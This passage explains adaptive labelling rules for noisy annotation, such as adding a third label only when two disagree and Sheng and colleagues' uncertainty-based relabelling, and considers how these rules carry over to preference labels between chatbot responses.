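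Similar rules can decide how many labels each pair gets. The simplest is to collect two labels and add a third only if they disagree. This always gives the same majority as three labels, but with an η of 20% it uses an average of 2.32 labels per pair. The 10,000 labels are then worth about 2,700 noiseless ones, compared with 2,090 when every pair gets three labels. Single labelling gives 3,600, but the rule does better once preparing a pair costs more than 0.8 times as much as labelling it once. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) tests a more flexible version, which keeps labelling an image until confidence in the answer passes a threshold or the image reaches a maximum number of labels. With an η of 20%, one label gives 80% confidence, and confidence reaches 94% when one answer has two more labels than the other.

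Such rules can waste labels if they measure doubt badly. Sheng and colleagues first gave extra labels to the examples with the most evenly split votes. This used most of the extra labels on a few examples and added none to those whose first labels happened to agree on the wrong answer. A 600 to 400 vote is more evenly split than a two to one vote, but its majority is far more certain. The researchers then calculated the chance that the majority was wrong, without assuming anything about the annotators' reliability beforehand. This chance is about 31% for a two to one vote, 6% for three to zero and practically zero for 600 to 400.

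The best rule combined this chance with the model's uncertainty about the example. With 40% of labels wrong, it averaged 79.5% accuracy across the 12 datasets, compared with 73.7% for spreading extra labels evenly.

The gain could be smaller for preference labels. Sheng and colleagues reversed labels at the same rate on every example, so a split vote was always due to chance, and more labels would correct it. When people split over two chatbot responses, the responses may be about equally good. The rule would then assign the most labels to the pairs where choosing the wrong response does the least harm.
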